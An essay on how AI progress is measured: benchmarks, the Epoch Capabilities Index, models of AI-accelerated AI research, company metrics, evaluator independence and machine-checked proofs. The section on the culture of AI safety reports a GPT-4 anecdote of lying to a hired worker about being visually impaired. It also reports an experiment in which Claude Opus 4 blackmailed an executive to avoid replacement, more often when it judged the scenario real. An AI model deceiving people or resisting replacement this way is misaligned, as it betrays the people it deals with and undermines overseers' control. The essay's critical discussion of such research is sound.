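Epoch's own benchmark, FrontierMath, is a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Its hardest level, Tier 4, opened in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 per cent of all its problems. Problems this hard are difficult to write correctly, and few people can check them.

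The corrections change the conclusion much less than that figure suggests. In September GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in the corrected Tier 4, then the last one as well. If errors had made 42 per cent of the original problems impossible to get right, the best model of July 2025 would have solved about 9 per cent of the sound ones instead of 5. A rise from 9 per cent to 100 in little more than a year is still very large. But with every problem solved, Tier 4 can no longer be used to measure further improvement, and Epoch has declared it saturated. Its questions are also already chosen and have answers that a computer can check, while mathematicians spend much of their time deciding which questions are worth asking.

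ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, built it from small interactive games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. On 3 September, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

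The two scores came from the same model run with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its choices. A long game produces more material than a model can easily process at once, so there has to be some way of choosing what to keep. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The higher score came from a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing this material.

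OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. That is a fair description of the model combined with OpenAI's software, and this may be the only result that matters to customers who get the same software. For comparing Astra with Opus 5, the foundation prefers the figure of 62.7 per cent. On that basis, the best score doubled in about six weeks, which is still fast. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Solving games that people can also solve is evidence that a system can match human learning in one setting, but it does not show how the system would learn a profession.

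### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If single benchmarks saturate and contain errors, one remedy is to combine many of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a method from educational testing called item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets one number for its capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a number *a* for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The model's expected score is

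1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as enough tests are shared between models. If an old model took test A, a newer one took tests A and B, and the latest took test B, the index can compare the old model with the latest. This works fairly well because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, whatever the cause.

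The curve has the same shape as METR's, but METR measures difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch estimates it from the models' scores. People therefore have no fixed place on the index. Only the difference between *C* and *D* affects the expected score, so adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any expected score. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

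By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 142.3 (o1, December 2024), 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) and 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026). Since 2024 it has risen about 14 or 15 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent time horizon. At fifteen points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which matches several recent estimates of METR's trend. This is some evidence that neither trend is due only to the choice of tests, but both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark.

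The steady rise does not show how far away superintelligence is, because no point on the scale corresponds to it. If the world's best specialists took the same tests and scored 160, Astra would be above them, but only on average and only on the tests in the index. A model can gain points by improving further at mathematics while remaining poor at something that no benchmark covers. By Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence would have to surpass people in virtually every domain, and a single average can't show that. A rise from 167 to 200 would show only that the newer model did better on tests hard enough to separate the two models.

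The index is better suited to measuring pace, but the result depends on whose models are included. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed draws on Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives the figure as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Epoch's public index shows no such jump at the frontier up to September. Naam points out that, on the public record, much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. The rest may appear in the public index once the unreleased models come out.

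### Work that is hard to score

Companies improve models fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and benchmark designers favour these tasks because they are easy to mark. The two tendencies reinforce each other, so tests are likely to be most common where AI is strongest.

METR tried to correct for this in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work requiring judgement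 than at programming.

In one of the new tasks, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations clearly useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly, told reporters that he welcomed such tests and was not surprised by the results. The results are weak evidence of a permanent limit, since models once failed at programming tasks that they now complete, but they do count against treating progress in programming as a measure of progress in everything.

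Tests of judgement also take longer to produce results. METR's staff can read a proposed evaluation in an afternoon, but it may take a year or two to find out whether a new line of research was worth starting. By then the model that suggested it will probably have been replaced several times.

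## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

An intelligence explosion requires that, when companies use each new model to help build the next, each improvement brings the following one sooner. Otherwise, AI can keep getting better for as long as companies keep buying chips and hiring researchers, but there will be no explosion. Good assumed that progress would speed up in this way, Chalmers set out premises for it, and Chan and colleagues expressed it as an equation. Evidence could now settle the question, because AI companies use AI for much of their own research.

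A faster pace of AI research does not by itself show that each improvement in AI leads to a larger one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, to explain the difference. Suppose a new technique makes AI 10 per cent better, and the better AI then contributes a further gain in the next development cycle. With a reproduction number of 0.6, the later gains are 6 per cent, 3.6 per cent and so on, and the total, including the first gain, is 25 per cent. With a number of 1.2, the later gains are 12 per cent, 14.4 per cent and so on, and they keep growing. A company whose number is below 1 can still double its pace by buying more chips or through a one-time boost from AI, while another company could pass 1 before anyone saw an acceleration.

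### The returns to research

The simplest model uses *r*, the number of times software performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, meaning all the research done so far. One doubling of performance therefore multiplies cumulative research by 2^(1/*r*), and the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. If AI does all the research and works twice as fast after each doubling, the time needed changes by a factor of

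2^(1/*r*)/2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 59 months | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 30 months | 5 years |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 21 months | 29 months |

The three rows differ little for the first few doublings, so an outside observer might need years to tell which one applied. Doublings shrink somewhat faster in Chan and colleagues' model at nearly the same *r*, because they also assume that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research.

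Published estimates of *r*, including those that Chan and colleagues used, fall on both sides of 1. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when progress is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when researchers find ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. One well-known estimate is that it triples every year. The companies' staff and chips have also roughly tripled every year, so by this estimate *r* is about 1.

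That result depends on which estimate of efficiency one chooses. Cunningham and colleagues list several, from teams led by Hans Gundlach, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Dividing each by the same tripling of research effort gives:

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Gundlach, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Ho, 2024 | 3 times | 1.0 |
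| Whitfill, 2025 | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 times | 2.1 |

The first three figures cover only the main stage of training, and the last two cover the whole process. If the lowest figure is right, progress would soon fade without more people and chips, whereas if the highest is right, progress would accelerate extremely fast. Researchers outside the companies have to infer efficiency from how good a model is and how much computing power they think went into it. Few companies have disclosed that computing power since 2024.

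### Whether scarce computing power breaks the loop

The simple model assumes AI can replace everything that goes into research, but researchers also need computers to try out their ideas. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might achieve little more than a thousand would. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent only about 10 per cent of its 2024 research computing on the final training of models it released. Most of the rest went on experiments.

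How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. Suppose people and computing power start out equally important, and a company then gets a thousand times as many researchers but no new chips. If the elasticity is 2, research output rises about 266-fold. If it is 1, output rises about 32-fold. If it is 0.5, output doesn't quite double, and it still wouldn't double with a million more researchers.

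In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the hiring and spending of four leading AI companies. When they treated all experiments alike, their estimate implied that researchers could easily replace computing power. When they allowed for the fact that experiments on larger models need more computing power, it implied that researchers could hardly replace it at all. Cunningham and co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. The data can't show which treatment is right, because nobody outside the companies knows how often a result from a small model holds for a large one.

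Computing power might also limit what the discoveries are worth. Gundlach's team found that many past improvements in efficiency pay off mainly in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a formula in which capability is

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* from 100 to a million adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

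However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they were expecting larger computers. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that work better on the chips they have. This reply is plausible but untested, because the supply has grown quickly throughout the history of large language models.

### What the companies count

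AI companies most often cite the share of their code that AI writes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and six months later he put the share at well over 30 per cent. In June 2024, Google's researchers explained that they calculated a share of this kind by dividing the number of characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones programmers typed. On that measure, a tool that completes half-written lines can score as highly as one that writes a whole program from a description.

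Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, or accepted into its shared programs, in May 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI* adds that the figure had been below 5 per cent before the company previewed its programming agent, Claude Code, and that code output per person had risen eightfold. If output is eight times as high and people write a fifth of it, each person now writes 1.6 times as much code without Claude as before, which is unlikely for people who spend their days directing agents. Perhaps Claude's code is longer than necessary and has led people to accept longer code in general, or perhaps AI also wrote much of what counts as human code.

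More code also means more to review, and human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Eight times as much code therefore doesn't mean research is going eight times as fast, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which comes closer to measuring research. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, defines AL3 as the level where AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction, and AL4 as the level where it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and did none of it at AL5.

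Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages. The company acknowledges that its own models did the rating. A model might overrate another model's part in a project, or miss what a researcher worked out before typing the first message. These errors would affect the level of the index more than its rise, unless the raters or the records changed between February and August.

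In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the 26 per cent figure the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time, and Claude did all of it instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the rest could add a much larger speedup, but the index doesn't measure it.

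In September OpenAI announced that it had reached a milestone, an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. OpenAI did the evaluation itself, using an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded. The agents generally succeeded more often in July than in January, but over the previous six months people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. "Intern" is a fair description of such a system, which is still a long way from doing research by itself.

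The same announcement reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. That counts all the time agents spend running, including on failed attempts. Experiments per researcher were at a record high, but the company's computing power had grown as well. Planning still accounted for very little of what agents wrote. Fewer people were asking for help on one of the main internal support channels. This is one of the more persuasive details because nobody was trying to impress the public with that number, and it suggests that agents solve some of the problems that used to hold researchers up.

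### Trials and case studies

Researchers can easily be wrong about how much AI helps them. In July 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues at METR published a randomised trial of 16 experienced programmers, who worked on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models from late 2024 and early 2025.

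The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The programmers knew their projects unusually well and used tools that are now old, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI companies in 2026. The gap between the programmers' estimates and the measured times is more relevant, because the companies still rely heavily on asking their staff how much AI speeds up their work.

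METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported early results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both results are consistent with no effect, as the confidence intervals run from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning programmers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the recruits. The true speedup was probably larger, because 30 to 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them without AI, and those are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most. METR concluded that it needed a different design.

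Surveys give higher figures. Cunningham and colleagues cite one that METR published in May 2026, in which technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and another in which Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times. When Anthropic used a staff survey in a February report on the risks of its models, METR (2026) found that the results provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions too coarse. METR thought Anthropic had too little evidence to be reassuring and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. It did not criticize Anthropic for exaggerating AI's contribution.

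Making a discovery also takes more than finishing programming tasks sooner, and the evidence on how well AI does research is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, in which AI's research ideas were rated highly compared with people's. They also cite a 2026 account by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra of four attempts at autonomous research, which showed weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out. In the AI companies' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems.

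METR has also tested AI agents on a problem with a clear score. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, and they made only small contributions.

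Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent like this to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The first harvest is impressive and easy, but then the robot has nothing left within reach. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If a program already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. AI could therefore cause a spurt of progress that soon ends. But a better model is like a taller robot, so the important question is how many more improvements each new generation of models can find.

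### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer that question for the present, while people still do much of the research. Their condition for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, one that would continue with no additional people or chips, is

*r* × *e* × *k* > 1

Here *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from a model one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index also provides *k*, which links efficiency to capability. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which makes *k* about 6.5 in the formula's units. If *r* is 1, *e* must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

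No one has measured *e*, so they estimated it from the survey of Anthropic's staff. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when no study had clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If engineers have since become 4 times as productive, the gain per point is

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 0.09

or 9 per cent. To reach the threshold, their productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but that it seems to be getting stronger. They add that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that faster engineering raises research output by less than it raises engineering output.

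The conclusion is uncertain because it depends on estimates of *r* and of how much AI raises productivity. If *r* is 2.1, as Ho's estimate for 2026 implies, the threshold drops to 7 per cent and the loop has already passed it. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold lately, which would lower *r*. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used by its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, but the current share can't be calculated without the starting one. If AI makes people only twice as productive, the gain is about 4 per cent per point, which is below either threshold.

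The 9 per cent is also an average over 16 points, whereas the loop depends on the most recent ones. Suppose AI doubled engineers' productivity over the first 11 points and doubled it again over the last 5. The recent gain would be about 15 per cent per point, right at the threshold. In a note about the paper, two of its authors at METR (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

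Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, is more confident that the loop is weak. He estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research without help. Cunningham's formula gives a similar shortfall if AI makes people 1.4 times as productive, the bottom of the range in METR's survey. The gain is then about 2 per cent per point, a seventh of what would sustain the loop. Much of the disagreement could therefore depend on how far one believes people's reports of their own productivity, which METR's first trial gives good reason to doubt.

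Naam adds in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many copies of a model helps less than people assume. In the experiments he reviews, more agents solve large numbers of problems faster, but their ability to solve harder ones soon stops improving. This is a serious objection to calculations that treat 20 million copies of an AI as 20 million researchers. The objection matters less if AI research consists mostly of trying many modest ideas, because a company then needs speed more than the ability to solve harder problems.

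The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes that view of AI research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models have become good at, where persistence uncovers many results that were within reach. The two fields are alike in that a computer can score the answer. But testing an idea about training may require a long experiment on thousands of chips, whereas a failed proof uses only the computing time needed to write and check it. Patel's comparison therefore works best if small experiments reliably predict how large models will perform. Whether they do is unknown, which is also why Whitfill and Wu arrived at two answers.

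### Evidence since October

In making his argument in September, Naam observed that AI progress had not yet sped up. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model that month, Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of its pace. This finding is compatible with METR's November estimate of roughly twice the earlier pace, because METR's range started at 1.5 times and a recent doubling may not last.

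METR's staff had seen data that Anthropic doesn't publish. In the passage that Noahpinion quotes, they say they could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. They guess that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research at a leading company, although it is still a guess about the cause, based on the company's own index of capability. Staff in Anthropic's survey felt four times as productive, while the company is progressing about twice as fast as before.

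Some readers thought it proved more than that. Woodhouse wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that if the pace had doubled, Anthropic had largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But Raj reports that Anthropic uses the term for a model that builds its successor fully autonomously, and by Anthropic's own index, Claude does no part of the work fully autonomously. One would expect a doubled pace both from a loop with a reproduction number below 1 that has recently become stronger and from the early stages of a loop with a reproduction number above 1.

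By contrast, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In work summarised by Noahpinion, they agree that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. These rising costs mean that part of the recent acceleration came from spending, which can't keep growing at its present rate for long. They don't rule out an explosion by themselves, because *r* can be above 1 while ideas get harder to find.

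### Which abilities would accelerate

Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead to superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could become extraordinarily good at programming, mathematics and making its own training more efficient while improving slowly at running a business or treating patients. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, also questions the common assumption that general superintelligence would arrive soon after companies automate AI research.

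Data may be the main reason for such a split, since AI can make and check its own practice problems in programming and mathematics but not in most other fields. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that those who expect a fast takeoff think AI would use this early advantage to find a way to learn as efficiently as people do, and would then need only a little experience of each new field. If automated researchers can find such a method, a narrow acceleration could quickly become a broad one. Otherwise, the loop could produce a superhuman AI researcher that still isn't superintelligent by Bostrom's definition.

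### The measurement that would settle it

An AI company could measure *e* with a randomised trial. It would give some research teams its newest model and others a model about five points lower on Epoch's index, keeping staff numbers and chips equal. After several months, it would compare how much each group had reduced the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard. With *r* at 1, the loop could sustain itself if the teams with the newer model had made about twice as much progress. An effect that large should show up even in a fairly small trial.

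The company would also have to publish how fast its algorithms are improving and how it divides its research budget between people, experiments and AI agents, because *r* depends on both. Cunningham and colleagues ask for these figures. They also suggest an easier way to investigate the computing bottleneck, by asking research managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, and both. The answers would be opinions, with all the weaknesses of the productivity surveys, but no comparable figures are public now.

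The trial would require some of the company's best researchers to spend months with an inferior model while rivals used their newest ones. The company would also have to repeat it as models improved, because *e* appears to be rising. METR had trouble persuading programmers to risk having to do even single tasks without AI.

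## Who checks the evidence

Even if an AI company ran such a trial, it would decide which results to publish, and nobody outside the company could repeat the trial. Much of the evidence for rapid progress has the same weakness. The people who know the most about an unreleased model work for the company that built it, often own shares in it, and control who else may test the model.

### Who pays and who has access

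Companies publish a system card with each major model. METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, publish evaluations. Epoch AI runs benchmarks and compiles scores. Other researchers post preprints, which have not yet passed peer review, or write on forums such as LessWrong, where many people who worry about AI discuss it.

| Evidence | Who pays | Access to unreleased models | Can outsiders repeat the work? |
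|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | The company | Complete | Only public tests on the released model |
| METR | Donors | By agreement with each company | Partly. METR publishes its method and some of its tasks |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | By voluntary agreement | Partly. Its testing software is public, but many of its tests are not |
| Epoch AI | Grants and contracts, some from AI companies | Occasional | Mostly, except for private problems such as FrontierMath's |
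| Preprints and forum posts | Employers, grants or nobody | Only for authors with company permission | If the author posts data and code |
| Peer-reviewed journals | Mostly universities and grants. Referees work unpaid | Rare | If the author posts data and code |
| International AI Safety Report | The British government | None. It reviews existing work | Readers can look up its sources |

No row combines full access with full independence. METR says it takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free use of their models, and a company that disliked a report could refuse access next time. Readers of METR's November report know that someone outside Anthropic has looked at the company's data, but they can't look themselves because Anthropic redacted parts of the report. The International AI Safety Report's experts run no tests of their own, so if the companies' figures are wrong,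 the report can only warn readers that nobody has confirmed them.

Paying for a benchmark can cast doubt on a company's results even if nobody cheats. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath. Epoch disclosed only around that time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and answers. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and admitted that it should have been more open. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it solved about 10 per cent. OpenAI may have used a different version or more computing power in December, and nobody has shown that it trained on the problems. But most readers in December had no reason to ask whether it had, because they didn't know about the arrangement.

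### The culture of AI safety

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, examines how people who worry about advanced AI decide what counts as knowledge. The researchers used qualitative methods to interpret what this community does and writes in four areas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, technical research, and prize competitions. They found that the community's efforts to recruit people and to produce knowledge reinforce each other, and that its members carry the resulting ideas into companies, universities and government.

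A student might meet an argument on a forum, take career advice from a group that accepts it, win a prize for an essay that develops it, and then do research on a grant, with the same donors funding each step. The argument can then gain supporters faster than it gains evidence, even if everyone involved is honest. Epoch, AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute have all received large grants from Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Agreement between these groups is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups. Still, the donors don't seem to dictate the answers, since the Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts AGI decades later than many in the community do.

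Ahmed and colleagues did not compare this community with any other, so their study can't show that its claims are wrong more often. Particle physicists also train their own recruits and referee one another's papers, but they can settle many of their disputes with an experiment, whereas people who forecast superintelligence have to wait to see whether they are right. The critics have a community too, and Ahmed and colleagues' paper appeared in the same issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL.

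A second criticism came from inside one of the evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute. Christopher Summerfield, a neuroscientist there, and colleagues wrote *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A scheming system secretly pursues goals its makers don't want. In one of the ape studies, the psychologist Herbert Terrace had a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, raised among people who taught him about 125 signs. Nim seemed to be making sentences, but when Terrace studied the videotapes, he found that Nim had mostly been copying signs his teachers had just made, and that his longer strings added little except repetition.

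Summerfield and colleagues argue that scientists studying apes read human traits into the animals, relied on anecdotes, and had no clear theory of what they were testing. They see the same faults in work on AI scheming. In one famous anecdote, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described the model hiring an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA and telling him that it was visually impaired. The story is less striking because a researcher had suggested the hiring website and carried out the steps for the model.

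Researchers who study scheming can fairly reply that one genuine case shows a behaviour is possible, which may matter most when the behaviour is dangerous. Some of their work also goes well beyond anecdote. In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, put 16 models in a fictional company where each could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. They ran the scenario many times, varied the motives, acknowledged that the situation was contrived and published their code, which lets others repeat the experiment. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those where it wrote that it was a test. The gap supports Summerfield's point that a dramatic transcript means little until someone has varied the conditions.

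### Whether peer review is too slow

The usual defence of preprints and forum posts is that AI changes faster than journals can publish. Bengio gave a similar reason in October 2025 for adding shorter updates to the International AI Safety Report, which had been annual. Kwa and colleagues posted their paper on time horizons in March 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that December. Between those dates, the best model's time horizon rose from about one hour to nearly five, so a policymaker who waited for peer review would have relied on a badly outdated figure.

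Referees are also less reliable than their reputation suggests. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 23 per cent of these papers, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Informal review can be quick and thorough. titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model came out about two months after the scenario. By contrast, the spreadsheet errors in Armstrong and Sotala's paper, which had appeared in a conference volume, stood for four years. Both checks depended on access to the data or the code.

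Journal authors have to answer their referees, but forum authors can ignore critics. Forum readers also choose what to examine, so a claim that most of them already believe may get less scrutiny. The wish to publish quickly therefore justifies publishing before review, but not skipping review altogether or withholding data, which takes no longer to post than the paper.

### What a computer can certify

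Reviewers struggled to check some mathematical proofs even before AI. The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that Thomas Hales submitted a proof about the densest way to pack spheres, which combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it. AI companies now use such checks to support their largest mathematical claims.

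On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had answered a question about the equations for fluid flow by finding that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. According to the company's account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, its agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17.

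Mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), but have learned little from the 166-page manuscript. It is also unclear how far the Lean check covers the manuscript. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain the problem with a school-level example. Someone wants to prove that

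*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1

and writes that the left side equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². That is wrong, because it equals (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the faulty proof into Lean, it produced a correct proof with the right factors. Lean accepted the result, and rightly so, but this did nothing to vindicate the original argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between OpenAI's manuscript and its Lean version. At one point, the manuscript states that a quantity can be controlled using four more derivatives of a function than the answer involves, while the Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. At another, the two use different arguments to reach different bounds. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the manuscript is wrong. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, and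 OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The theorem therefore looks secure, but human referees still need to check the written proof.

In October, OpenAI also released several hundred manuscripts by the same unreleased model. The Next Web counted 722, while Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, gives 719. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI says the rest could contain errors. At one manuscript a week, a mathematician would need about 14 years to referee them all.

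Later that month OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof until a committee of five physicists is convinced that it is correct. Until then, other mathematicians cannot check it. Withholding the proof may prevent an embarrassing mistake, but OpenAI could have avoided taking credit for an unchecked result by delaying the announcement too.

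Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has had the most thorough check. He released it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the reviewers list what they had confirmed within a day:

1. The hypothesis is stated correctly. They used the definition in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, which specialists had already examined.
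2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people did this and got the same exported file.
3. The code proves that statement and not an easier one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last check is less circular than it sounds. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean relies on a small piece of code that applies fixed logical rules, unlike the statistical guesswork of a language model. A bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another written separately. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent.

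Anybody with a large enough computer can repeat the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), which gives the files and commands. The fastest check takes under four minutes on a powerful machine. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his own checks with Claude Code, but readers don't have to trust his results because they can run the checks without Claude Code.

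The certificate covers the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation to one family of related functions named after Dirichlet, but not every broader version mathematicians have proposed. It also doesn't make the argument understandable. The machine-written draft runs to more than 250,000 pages. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who considers the proof extremely likely to be correct but says no human understands it yet.

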